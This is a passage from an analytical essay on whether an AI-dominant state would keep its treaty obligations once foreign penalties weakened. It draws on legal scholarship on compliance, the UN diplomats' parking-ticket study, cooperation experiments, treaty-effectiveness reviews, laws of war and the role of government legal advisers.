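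Governments write such documents partly for foreign readers, so they are weak evidence of what officials believe. They are better evidence of which arguments officials would use. An AI-dominant United States could most easily say that its own constitution or Congress had final authority, while an AI-dominant China could say that an obligation did not extend to matters of sovereignty or security. China's constitution also condemns the domination of other countries, so its leaders would have to explain why their own position was not hegemony. They might keep some treaties to make that explanation believable.

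## The sceptical case from interest and power

Sceptics judge a government less by how it describes itself than by what it does when the law and its interests diverge, and they think it usually follows its interests. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Eric Posner, Koh's critic at Chicago, made the best-known version of this case in their 2005 book *The Limits of International Law*. In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, they restate the book's central claim that states create and maintain international law by pursuing their own interests, in light of what other states want and how much power each has.

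The sceptics accept that international law is real. On their account, treaty terms matter because they settle what counts as cooperation, and cooperation is often stable because each side does best by continuing it. They doubt only that states feel any pull towards compliance beyond self-interest. They also expect violations when the balance of power shifts, unless states anticipate the problem and renegotiate first.

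### Four patterns that resemble obedience

In their 2005 book, Goldsmith and Posner sort apparent compliance into four patterns. One is *coincidence of interest*, in which a state does what the rule requires because it has no reason to do anything else. In the 1900 judgment that made international law "part of our law", the US Supreme Court held that an old custom protected fishing boats like the two that the American navy had captured off Cuba during the war with Spain. Goldsmith and Posner reread the history as an example of coincidence of interest, arguing that navies had mostly spared fishing boats when they had little to gain by taking them.

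In *coordination*, each state wants to do whatever the others do, as with the rules on how ships pass one another. In *cooperation*, each state could gain by cheating once but doesn't, because the other side would then stop cooperating. In *coercion*, a strong state threatens a weaker one until it complies. In each pattern, states act as the rule requires without needing its legal status as a reason.

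Goldsmith and Posner did not consider AI dominance, but it would affect some of these patterns more than others. Coincidence of interest would last as long as the interests did, and most coordination would survive too. Cooperation would suffer most because it depends on the other side's ability to respond to a breach. Coercion would no longer work on the dominant state, which could use it more freely on others. Overall compliance with international law might even rise while the dominant state itself complied less.

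Goldsmith and Posner also argue that multilateral treaties mostly combine coordination with deals between pairs of states. If they are right, a state could keep its word to a strong party and break it to a weak one under the same treaty, so its compliance could decline before it dominated every other state.

### What Goldsmith and Posner assume

Goldsmith and Posner's theory has less bearing on internalized law than it first appears to, because they excluded any preference for complying with international law from their account of what states want. They left open whether leaders and citizens have such a preference, calling it "an empirical question that we do not purport to resolve". They wanted to see how much they could explain without it. They also thought that explaining compliance by a preference for compliance was unenlightening, since it does not explain why states keep some rules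 and break others.

Assuming that law affects a state's behaviour only through its interests is a sensible way to build a theory, but it limits what the theory can tell us about AI dominance. It follows easily from this assumption that a state beyond punishment will break inconvenient rules. Koh and the identity theorists dispute the assumption.

In a second simplification, almost as important as the first, Goldsmith and Posner treat the preferences of a state's leaders as the state's interest because, they argue, leaders decide what it does. Courts, legal advisers and coast guards then count only as influences on the leaders. This makes it hard to account for an official who follows a rule without asking the leaders, as happened with the Haitian boat stopped off Florida.

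The record of actual states has not settled the matter. Goldsmith and Posner welcome the large body of statistical research since 2005, but they acknowledge that it examines particular treaties and does not test general theories. Posner suggested, while discussing a later book of his on the site Rorotoko, that nobody who thinks the United States acts in its interest should have been surprised by George W. Bush's supposedly lawless conduct or by Barack Obama's decision to continue many of Bush's policies. That continuity fits his view, but it also fits the view that government agencies carry on with whatever they are already doing, which is the mechanism Koh relies on.

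### Guzman's more hopeful version

Andrew Guzman, another American law professor, also assumes that states are self-interested but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *The Promise of International Law* (2006), a review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, he argues that the theory does not require pessimism, even about problems involving many states. His 2008 book *How International Law Works* attributes compliance to reciprocity, retaliation and reputation.

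*Reciprocity* means that the other side stops following the rule too. *Retaliation* means that it takes extra steps to punish the offender, which usually harms itself somewhat as well. *Reputation* means that states outside the dispute trust the offender's promises less, so they ask for more in the next negotiation or refuse to negotiate at all.

All three are external sanctions, so Guzman's optimism would not carry over to an AI-dominant state. Posner and Sykes write in *Economic Foundations of International Law* that, without a world government, international law must enforce itself, which requires states to believe that others will retaliate if they break an agreement. Guzman and the pessimists disagree about how often ordinary states expect such retaliation, but an AI-dominant state would hardly expect it at all.

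### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the internal sources of compliance would have to achieve. Suppose that a state would gain 10 units of whatever its leaders value by breaking a certain treaty. It would lose 6 units through retaliation, 3 through damage to its reputation, and 4 through internal effects, which range from a fight with its own lawyers to its leaders' shame.

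| | Before dominance | After dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breach | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of retaliation | 6 | 1 |
| Cost of lost reputation | 3 | 1 |
| Internal cost of breaking the law | 4 | 4 |
| Total cost | 13 | 6 |
| What the state does | Complies | Breaches |

If G is the gain, R the cost of retaliation, P the cost of lost reputation and I the internal cost, the state complies when

I ≥ G − R − P.

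Before dominance, the right-hand side is 10 − 6 − 3, so an internal cost of 1 is enough. Afterwards it is 10 − 1 − 1, so the internal cost must reach 8. The state's respect for law has not changed, but the minimum needed is now eight times as high.

Before dominance, a state with an internal cost of 2 for breaking a treaty and a state with an internal cost of 9 would both have complied, but only the second would comply afterwards. We therefore cannot infer from a long history of keeping a treaty whether the state would keep it once the penalties had gone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about good compliance records also applies, because the treaty may have required little.

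The example treats the costs as independent, but they may not be. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite studies of individual contracts in which coercive sanctions seem to crowd out people's other reasons for keeping an agreement, and explore whether too much outside enforcement could do the same to international agreements. If it does, the internal cost might rise once sanctions disappeared. But a rise from 4 to 8 would be large, and a motive weakened by heavy enforcement will not necessarily recover when the enforcement stops.

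### Schauer's doubts about obedience

The internal cost might also be much smaller than 4. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer asked how often people obey a law simply because it is the law. By his test, they do so only when the law requires something they would otherwise think mistaken and they follow it without fearing a penalty. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong acts consistently with the law but does not obey it in this sense.

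In *Do People Obey the Law?*, Schauer (2014) agrees with the legal scholar Laurence Claus that people are less inclined to obey authority than is usually assumed. H. L. A. Hart had imagined a "puzzled man" who will do what the law requires once somebody tells him what that is. *Coercion and the Law*, The New Rambler's review of Schauer's book *The Force of Law*, reports Schauer's objection that Hart offered no evidence that such people are common. The review also cites counterevidence from the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose surveys found that people obey laws even without coercive sanctions.

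In *Free Speech and Obedience to Law*, Schauer explains why he found those surveys inconclusive. All but one of Tyler's questions failed to separate laws that people agreed with from laws they thought wrong. In response to the remaining question, people said they were more willing to obey objectionable laws if the government had made them by fair procedures. But believing that one ought to obey is different from obeying. Schauer gave the example of believing that he ought to lose weight but eating bacon anyway. He concluded that we do not know whether people who disagree with a law actually follow it more often when they have had a chance to object.

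He extended these doubts to officials, hypothesizing that they rarely obey the law just because it is the law. He added that voters seldom punish officials for illegal acts when they like the results. If this is true at home, where courts are close by, it is hard to see why officials would show more respect for a treaty that nobody can enforce.

By Schauer's standard, much of the evidence for internalization is weak. An official who admits chemical inspectors because she thinks inspections prevent weapons programmes is acting on her own judgment. The Coast Guard incident is stronger evidence, because officials dropped their plan to return the Haitians when they learned of a legal opinion, but they may have done so because they expected a lawsuit.

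But the test may be too narrow. A treaty can give an official moral reasons she would not otherwise have. If other countries have opened their chemical plants because hers promised to do the same, she may think it unfair to shut the inspectors out, whatever she thinks of the inspections. She is then neither afraid of a penalty nor deferring to law as such. Dominance would leave this reason intact, since breaking a promise is just as unfair when the other country is weak. It is less certain whether this reason would move her superiors.

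### What dominant states have done

The United States after the Cold War is the closest thing to a real test of the sceptics' predictions. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the American lead was so large that outside pressures did little to constrain its security policy. They considered four pressures that other scholars expected to restrain even a superpower: rival coalitions, economic dependence, the need to keep international institutions working, and the need for others to see its power as legitimate.

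Many scholars had warned that if the United States flouted one set of rules, other governments would stop trusting it in every area. In their argument about institutions, Brooks and Wohlforth reply that a state has several reputations, each tied to a kind of agreement, so a government can be unreliable on arms control and still find willing partners on trade. If they are right, the worked example's figure of 3 units for lost reputation was probably too high for the United States even before any lead in AI.

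The Iraq war partly supports the sceptics. The United States invaded in 2003 without clear authority from the UN Security Council, and no coalition formed to stop it. But Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, and the US army had to change its plans. The vote had several causes, including strong public opposition to the war, so we cannot say how much the legal dispute contributed to the refusal.

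Brooks and Wohlforth's findings make it hard to explain American compliance by fear of sanctions. If outside pressure was already weak, something else must have kept the United States in most of its treaties. Koh would credit American institutions, but a sceptic would answer that the treaties mostly suited the United States, since it had done so much to write them.

In *International Law in Times of Hegemony*, a 2005 article that also looks back to earlier great powers, the international lawyer Nico Krisch argues that dominant states have good reasons to want international law, because it makes their power look legitimate and spares them from having to impose every demand by force. But it also treats states as formally equal, which dominant states find confining. So they tend to use the law where it helps them, stay out of it where it does not, and try to reshape it to give themselves a special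 place.

The Security Council, for example, gives its five permanent members a special place. In 2001 it ordered every country to make the financing of terrorism a crime, which would normally have taken a treaty that each government could refuse to join. Only the permanent members could have vetoed the order. A dominant state can also replace international law with its own. Since the 1980s American presidents have reported each year on whether other countries are doing enough against the drug trade, and those judged to be failing can lose American aid.

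Krisch's argument exposes a gap in the worked example, which assumes the state can only comply or breach. Suppose it can also leave the treaty lawfully, gaining 10 but losing 2 to foreign complaints and another 2 to delay and argument at home. The internal loss from breaking the law does not arise, because leaving is lawful, so raising that loss from 4 to 8, or even to 80, would not keep the state in. A strong legal identity could even make leaving more attractive. The United States left the ABM Treaty in roughly this way.

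### Habit as an answer to the arithmetic

Koh and the Chayeses could object that this account misdescribes how officials behave, because a real habit keeps a breach from coming up for decision at all, rather than adding one more cost for leaders to weigh. The political scientist Ted Hopf made a similar case in *The Logic of Habit in International Relations* (2010), arguing that much of what states do is automatic and involves neither a calculation of costs nor a judgment about norms.

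This objection changes the prediction. Suppose that after dominance the state would gain more than it lost by breaching a treaty, but that each year there is only a 5 percent chance of a senior official seriously proposing it. The treaty then has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, since 0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.6. If the yearly chance were 20 percent, the treaty's chance would fall to about 11 percent. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they show that habit could protect a treaty for a while by keeping officials from proposing a breach, even if it didn't outweigh the gains from one.

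As with the Chayeses' efficiency argument, minor treaties would benefit most, because officials have less reason to reconsider them.

Some internalized rules work even when people notice that they could break them. The philosopher Joseph Raz described *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A judge who refuses a bribe need not have compared the money with her salary, because she thinks a judge may not take a bribe into account. An official who took this attitude to a treaty would keep complying after a colleague proposed a breach, whereas one who complied only out of habit might not.

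A sceptic can always redescribe the judge's attitude as a very strong aversion to breaking the law, which officials weigh against the gain from breaking it. If so, officials should give way whenever the gain gets large enough, and states should break treaties more often as the stakes rise. If respect for law is instead an exclusionary reason, the size of the gain should matter little until officials abandon the attitude altogether. The American record seems to fit the sceptic's description better, since the country obeyed small rules and left a large arms treaty, but one country's behaviour cannot settle the question.

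### When gains and aims change with power

So far the example has held fixed two numbers that AI dominance might change. Patell and Guest describe both changes. They ask what would convince rivals that a dominant state would not threaten their survival, but the same difficulties apply to whether a state would actually keep its word.

The *power-shift problem* is that a promise has to hold in a future where the state is far stronger than when it made the promise. Its past conduct may then be a poor guide, and the gain from breaking its word may dwarf any cost that others can arrange. If the gain in the example rose from 10 to 100 and external costs stayed at 2, the internal cost would have to reach 98. (The external costs do not fall to zero because, as Patell and Guest expect, a breach would still cost even a dominant state some of its reputation.)

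A state's incentive to break a treaty depends on how much more it could get by breaking the rules than by keeping them, and AI dominance need not increase that difference for every treaty. A state that AI had made enormously rich might gain little from breaking a tariff agreement, for example. The power shift is most dangerous for treaties that prevent a state from gaining lasting control over others.

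One response is to restore an external penalty for breach in advance. Patell and Guest discuss *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the state loses if it breaks its promise. For instance, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. But they note that a state strong enough to overrun its rivals might also take its chips back by force.

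The *type-shift problem* concerns the state's aims. Standard models of bargaining give each state a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit overwhelming power. Real governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds. Rivals may suspect that a state will grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, especially since no official has ever held that much power. (Writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications of AI systems is one of the safeguards that Patell and Guest consider.)

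Patell and Guest show with a short calculation how little doubt it takes to undo a promise. Let p be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive after gaining its advantage, V the rival's loss if that happens, and c what the rival would lose by going to war beforehand to prevent it. The rival holds back only if

p ≤ c / V.

If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from subjugation, it will tolerate at most a one-in-five chance of subjugation. The rival's fear does not show that power would actually change a state's aims. But if power did change them, legal identity would be a vulnerable restraint, because the internal penalty for breaking the law could fall from 4 to 2 just when it needed to be 8.

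Rivals would also find it hard to tell beforehand whether a state is aggressive or restrained. In the basic model, an aggressive state copies whatever a restrained one does, because looking restrained averts a war and lets it exploit its advantage later. The exception is a state that would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. A government that planned to drop its treaties once dominant would therefore have good reason to keep them carefully until then.

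## Whether rule-keeping outlasts penalties

If penalties disappeared, Koh would expect officials to keep following most rules, at least for a time, while Goldsmith and Posner would expect them to start breaking the inconvenient ones. Nobody has seen this happen in an AI-dominant state, but researchers have studied on New York streets, in laboratories and in wars how people and governments treat rules that nobody enforces, or that only some people enforce.

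### Diplomats and parking tickets

Until the autumn of 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could ignore parking tickets because diplomatic immunity meant that nobody could make them pay. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, the economists Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the city's records from November 1997 to November 2005 to study how officials from 149 countries behaved. By the end of 2002, diplomats had left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid and owed over $18 million.

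The case also involves international law. The 1961 Vienna Convention, the treaty behind modern diplomatic immunity, requires diplomats to respect the laws of their host country. A diplomat who blocked a fire hydrant therefore neglected an international duty as well as a local one, and faced no legal penalty for either.

Diplomats' parking behaviour varied widely, as these figures from Fisman and Miguel show. If only penalties mattered, nearly all diplomats would have parked wherever they liked.

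| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| China | 9.6 | 0.07 |
| Russia | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country. A score like Norway's rather than Nigeria's was associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets, after adjusting for mission size. Differences in national income did not explain the pattern. But the simple correlation between corruption rankings and tickets per diplomat was weak, at about 0.18 in absolute value. Colombia and Ecuador scored badly for corruption, yet their diplomats left no tickets unpaid. Corruption at home therefore helps to predict diplomats'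 behaviour on average, but is a poor guide to any one country.

The diplomats may also have feared trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, few of them about diplomats from the outlet's own country. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their stay did not leave New York sooner, which suggests that their governments were not recalling them. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that neither check is conclusive. Countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many violations as otherwise similar countries. They attribute this to goodwill, but a government worried about losing its aid might have told its diplomats to behave. The city had no way to collect its fines, but fear of other external sanctions may still have influenced the diplomats.

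### What changed in New York

Diplomats broke the parking rules more often the longer they stayed. Fisman and Miguel's estimate implies that violations rose by about 6 percent each time a diplomat's stay doubled in length. They write that violations rose by 8.4 percent with each additional month, which would more than double them within a year, but their regression uses the logarithm of the number of months.

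The proportional increase was larger for diplomats from countries with little corruption. Doubling the length of stay was associated with an estimated rise of about 11 percent for a country with Norway's corruption score and between 4 and 5 percent for one with Nigeria's. Fisman and Miguel take this as a sign that good habits partly wore away where nobody enforced the rules. The conclusion is tentative because the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant when the analysis followed changes within each diplomat's own record. Diplomats from the least corrupt countries also started with hardly any violations, so even a large proportional increase added few tickets.

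In October 2002 the State Department let New York City take diplomatic plates away from vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations then fell by more than 98 percent. They had also dropped after the September 2001 attacks, but much less steeply. Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect here than differences between national cultures did.

That result supports the sceptics for the group as a whole, because a modest penalty improved the conduct of most of the worst offenders when conscience and habit had not. But the Norwegians had no room to improve, since they had paid or avoided every ticket for five years without that penalty. How a state behaves once it no longer faces penalties might therefore depend heavily on whether its officials are more like Norway's diplomats or Kuwait's.

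The 2002 change also differs from AI dominance in that the city introduced a penalty, whereas dominance would remove one. Diplomats' arrival in New York is the better comparison. They came from countries where they could presumably be fined to a city where they could not, and they often kept their old habits at first.

The comparison with a government is still loose. A diplomat could park illegally without anyone's permission, but a minister who wanted to turn away chemical weapons inspectors would need other officials to cooperate, and some might object. On the other hand, the minister might have more to gain, such as a secret weapons programme, and could more easily tell herself that she was serving her country.

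### Cooperation learned in a laboratory

The parking study cannot show how the diplomats acquired their habits. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create habits by randomly assigning people to groups in which cooperation either paid or did not.

Participants first played a series of *prisoner's dilemmas*, in which two players each chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 4 units if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. A player who defected against a cooperative partner earned 5 units in one group and 6 in the other, and the partner got nothing. After each round, the same pair played again with probability δ. Otherwise, each player moved on to a new partner.

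If a defection ends cooperation for good, it costs the defector 3 units in every later round, because each round then pays 1 instead of 4. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so cooperation can last only if

gain from defecting once ≤ 3 × δ / (1 − δ).

In the cooperative group δ was 7/8, so the expected loss was 21 units against a gain of 1, and most people learned to cooperate. In the other group δ was 1/8, so the expected loss was about 0.43 units against a gain of 2, and most people learned to defect. The formula from Downs and colleagues has the same logic.

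Everyone then played games with strangers, each only once, so nobody could be punished later. In the *dictator game*, a player receives 100 units and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. People from the cooperative group gave 22.7 percent on average, while those from the other group gave 9.5 percent. In another game, players decided how much to return to someone who had trusted them with money, and the averages were 33.7 and 22.1 percent. This experiment had 96 participants. In a second experiment, with 122 participants, people who had learned to cooperate also paid more to punish selfish behaviour towards others.

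Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans, who gave to people who had not played in the earlier rounds. Average giving was 27.4 and 16.5 percent, so the original participants were probably not just repaying their earlier partners' kindness.

These effects are large for less than twenty minutes of practice, and random assignment makes the causal claim much firmer than in the parking study. But Peysakhovich and Rand had no untrained group for comparison, so good incentives may have made people more generous, or bad ones less generous. The stakes were also tiny. The gap in the first dictator game was about 13 units, worth 44 cents.

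Participants also took a short test of maths puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The earlier games changed the later behaviour of those who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no statistically significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand infer that the habit works through quick, intuitive decisions and that careful thought can override it. If governments are similar, which is a large assumption, habit would protect a treaty better in routine work, such as arranging visas for inspectors, than after a cabinet had asked for a paper on the costs and benefits of leaving.

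### How quickly the lesson wears off

Peysakhovich and Rand tested people immediately after the training and not again, so their results cannot show whether the effect would have lasted even a day. They point to two experiments that come closer to removing a penalty. Duffy and Ochs (2009) and Fréchette and Yuksel (2013) had people play repeated games in which cooperation could pay, then changed the games so that it no longer could. Cooperation fell sharply. It was slightly higher in the first decision after the change than in later ones, but soon became extremely low.

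That seems to weaken the argument from habit, but Peysakhovich and Rand offer two replies. Outside the laboratory, people spend most of their lives under institutions that reward cooperation. This renews the habit every day, and the habit can spread to the rare cases where cooperation isn't rewarded. Even a habit that soon fades can have lasting effects if it starts people on a pattern worth continuing for other reasons.

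The first reply would be a reason to expect an AI-dominant state to keep its treaties if its officials still worked under courts, audits and promotion rules that punished illegality at home. They might then treat treaties with the same care, because they made no sharp distinction between domestic and international law. But officials could learn to make that distinction, much as drivers learn to keep to the limit near a known speed camera and go faster elsewhere. The second reply is a weaker reason, because the dominant state would have less to gain from mutual cooperation.

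Penalties can also make it harder to learn whom to trust. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, ran an experiment in which players met a series of randomly chosen partners, sometimes with fines for defecting and sometimes without. Cooperating without a fine is evidence that a partner is cooperative, but a partner who cooperates under threat of a fine may only be avoiding it. Players cooperated 10 percent more after meeting a cooperative partner than after meeting a defecting one if that earlier match had no fine, but only 5 percent more if it had one.

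In the early games, past fines even reduced current cooperation. An earlier version of the work, *How Legal Spillovers Interact with Learning*, also describes a strong positive effect of recent enforcement, mostly because fines had made people cooperate and they kept cooperating afterwards. Past enforcement can therefore help or harm later cooperation, depending on whether people have had time to learn what the others are like.

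The same uncertainty could arise inside a government. While foreign penalties work, nobody needs to find out which officials would insist on keeping a treaty without them. Once the state is dominant and those penalties no longer work, an official who objected to a breach would have to guess whether her colleagues would support her. She might stay quiet even if most of them agreed with her. Rule-keeping could therefore collapse faster than anyone's values change, though this is an inference from games between strangers.

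Experience under one set of rules does not always affect later behaviour. Peysakhovich and Rand cite work by Bohnet and Huck in which repeated dealings with the same partner did not affect trust in later one-off games. They also cite work by Cooper and Stockman in which the effects of earlier rules were small and very short-lived. In Herz and Taubinsky's experiments, by contrast, experience of fierce market competition reduced people's concern for fairness for some time afterwards. The results seem to depend on the kind of rule people experienced, and there is no experiment on a rule that resembles a treaty.

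### Treaties with and without enforcement

Studies of governments don't require generalizing from individuals to states, but they lack random assignment. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on what treaties achieve. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. The team combined the results of the 82 better ones.

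Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, the sea and humanitarian problems had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only feature of treaty design that seemed to help, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Complaint, oversight and transparency arrangements made no detectable difference.

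This result is awkward for Chayes and Chayes's managerial model, which relies on reporting and review, and it fits the claim by Downs and colleagues that demanding treaties need enforcement. But the review measured whether treaties had their intended effects, and a state can comply fully with a shallow treaty that changes nothing. The review is therefore better evidence on whether penalties help treaties achieve those effects than on whether states stop complying without penalties.

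In an interview with Nautilus, a member of the team said that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they contained enforcement mechanisms. This finding supports the habit theorists less than it first seems to, because a treaty without an enforcement clause can still be backed by sanctions. Under a trade agreement with no court or schedule of fines, for example, each party can still raise its own tariffs in reply to a breach. An AI-dominant state might face neither formal enforcement nor such retaliation.

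Evaluations that measured a treaty's impact from signature found larger effects than those that started from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty socializes governments, and that this may matter more than the legal process that follows. That explanation would fit Goodman and Jinks's account. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, or their early enthusiasm may wear off, in which case a habit would have to form before it did. The comparison cannot settle which explanation is right because it is between different studies, not between stages of the same treaties.

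Averages can also hide cases where domestic institutions secure compliance. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to increases in child labour. However, *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, warns that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method, and cites earlier work by Simmons that found a weak benefit for measles vaccination. An analysis in Good Authority, a political science publication, finds that child labour fell significantly in democracies that ratified a different treaty, the Minimum Age Convention, but did not fall meaningfully in non-democracies that ratified it.

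Democracies with a lot of child labour were also less likely to ratify the Minimum Age Convention. That suggests they expected to have to keep it, and the study's statistical methods are meant to allow for this choice. The result supports Koh's view that domestic institutions can give a treaty force when foreign penalties are weak. It does not show that compliance became a habit, because voters, courts and campaigners can also punish a government.

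### Reciprocity in war

War gives states strong reasons to break the rules, and there are no police to stop them. The political scientist James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and subjects ranging from poison gas to the treatment of prisoners. He found strong signs of reciprocity. Each side tended to keep or break the rules as its enemy did, especially where both had ratified the relevant treaty.

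Ratification was also associated with better conduct among democracies, but not among other states. This may partly reflect a sense of legal obligation, or pressure from voters and soldiers who knew what their government had promised. But Guzman or a sceptic would predict most of the pattern. Under a treaty, each army knows what to expect from the other, and the prospect of retaliation explains much of the remaining compliance. If an AI-dominant state fought a weak opponent, that prospect would largely disappear.

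The history of poison gas suggests how much the threat of retaliation could matter to whether states keep a rule. Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. Italy still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, against an army that could not retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Germany had large stocks of gas, including nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but did not use them on the battlefield against enemies who could retaliate with gas.

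The United States is a better example for the habit theorists. By 1945 Japan could do little in reply to an American gas attack, and the United States had not ratified the protocol, yet it did not use gas. In 1943 President Roosevelt had called such weapons inhumane and promised that his country would never use them first. Fear of retaliation against China or other allies may also have played a part. The restraint applied only to gas, and American bombers were burning Japanese cities at the time. But it held in a brutal war even though using gas might have saved American lives, which is a much stronger temptation than the convenience of parking illegally.

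### How long a habit might last

Studies of rule-keeping without penalties cover very different lengths of time. In the laboratory, cooperation decayed within a single session once it stopped paying. Among diplomats in New York, compliance declined far more slowly. For a country with Norway's corruption score, Fisman and Miguel's estimates imply that a diplomat would break the parking rules almost twice as often at the end of a five-year stay as in the first month, though still very rarely. The estimates also imply that habits weaken fastest at the beginning, but this follows from the model's logarithmic form, so it isn't an independent finding.

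At the other extreme, Peysakhovich and Rand cite Nunn and Wantchekon's finding that people whose ancestors lived in the parts of Africa that suffered most from the slave trade are still less trusting today. This suggests that attitudes can outlast the conditions that created them by a century or more.

The difference probably depends largely on how much people lose by keeping the old habit. In the laboratory games, anyone who went on cooperating lost money in every round. A Norwegian diplomat who went on parking legally lost a few minutes, and her colleagues were probably doing the same. People who distrust strangers in a distrustful place may be acting sensibly. If this explanation is right, how fast an AI-dominant state lost its habits would depend less on how long it had kept a treaty than on how much the treaty burdened it each year. The state might go on admitting inspectors to old chemical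 plants for decades. A treaty that limited military use of its best AI would be a burden officials noticed constantly, so the habit of keeping it would weaken faster.

A deliberate decision threatens habit more than slow erosion does, because an AI-dominant state's leaders could suddenly end a practice that thousands of officials would have continued. Something other than routine would have to supply the large internal cost needed to prevent a breach in the earlier calculation.

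Governments also lose habits when their officials are replaced. The diplomats in New York had learned to park at home, where they could be fined, and they returned there after a few years. In a state that stayed dominant for twenty years, many of the officials who had learned to admit inspectors when refusal still brought penalties would have retired. Their successors would know the practice only as office routine. They might take it for granted, as Koh's children do with seat belts, or they might ask why they bother. No experiment has run long enough to show which is more likely. Much would depend on who trained them and whether anyone was responsible for explaining the reasons for the practice.

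## Whether government lawyers can hold leaders to the law

Koh's argument relies on a government's own lawyers to help keep it within the law. An AI-dominant state would depend on them even more, because it would no longer face foreign penalties. Governments have left detailed records of arguments between leaders and their lawyers, including several that the lawyers lost.

### Where a proposal meets a lawyer

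If an American official wanted to turn away chemical weapons inspectors, the proposal would normally go through the office of the State Department's Legal Adviser, a post that dates from 1931 (Daskal, *Shaping Foreign Policy in Times of Crisis*). Virtually no major foreign policy decision can go ahead without the office's clearance, according to Scharf (2009) in *International Law in Crisis*. This gives the lawyers a chance to object before anyone decides. If lawyers in different departments cannot agree, the president normally receives both opinions.

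The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has more influence. By tradition, its opinions bind the whole executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them, which rarely happens. But almost nothing obliges officials to consult it, and they do so mostly because they expect one another to. In Britain, the Foreign Office has its own legal advisers. The attorney general and the solicitor general, known as the Law Officers, rank above them and are politicians as well as lawyers.

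Military lawyers advise commanders on targets, prisoners and the rules for opening fire. Many governments also have lawyers review new weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to conduct these reviews, and the United States, which has not joined, conducts them under its own rules. A lawyer should therefore review an AI weapon before it is used in battle.

None of these lawyers can order a leader to do anything. The leader can reject their advice, find another lawyer, or avoid asking.

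### How law might restrain a president from within

In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, the American law professors Bradley and Morrison (2013) ask how law could constrain a president in areas where courts seldom rule. Their first answer is internalization. Law school teaches future officials to take law seriously on its own terms. Offices such as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) also have traditions, including following their own past opinions under new presidents, that give them some distance from politics. A president needs these officials to act, so their respect for law can restrain him even if he does not respect it himself.

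The second is the penalty for seeming to break the law. A lawyer who defends an indefensible position may lose colleagues' respect and struggle to find work after leaving government, and a president who acts illegally gives opponents in Congress something to attack. Bradley and Morrison call these penalties external sanctions, but they are domestic, so a lead over other states would not remove them.

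Finally, presidents almost always defend their actions in legal terms, and what they have said can then constrain them, an effect Elster calls the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Koh helped make such a defence in 2011, when he told the Senate as Legal Adviser that the American bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities". He argued that a law limiting unauthorised hostilities to sixty days therefore did not apply, and the bombing continued.

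Bradley and Morrison's best example concerns a secret warrantless surveillance programme under George W. Bush. In 2004 the attorney general, his deputy and the head of the Office of Legal Counsel refused to certify it as legal unless the White House changed it. Bush told the deputy, James Comey, that the president decided what the law was for the executive branch. Comey agreed but said that he decided what the Justice Department could certify. When the White House threatened to go ahead anyway, the department's leaders prepared to resign, and the White House accepted the changes.

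The dispute is strong evidence that lawyers can narrow a policy a president cares about. But it concerned American law, and the lawyers may have been protecting their reputations as well as their principles. The programme continued in its altered form. Bradley and Morrison do not claim that law restrains presidents enough. According to NYU Law's *Presidential Practice*, Morrison has said that legal argument can constrain presidents as long as the press, Congress, the legal profession and civil society pay attention. An AI-dominant state that kept its legal reasoning secret would prevent much of that attention.

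### What former legal advisers remembered

Michael Scharf, a law professor who had worked in the Legal Adviser's office, wanted to test Goldsmith and Posner's claim that international law has no influence of its own. In 2004 he and Paul Williams brought together eight former Legal Advisers and asked each about the three most important crises of his time in office. Two more later answered by email. Scharf and Williams published the accounts in a 2010 book.

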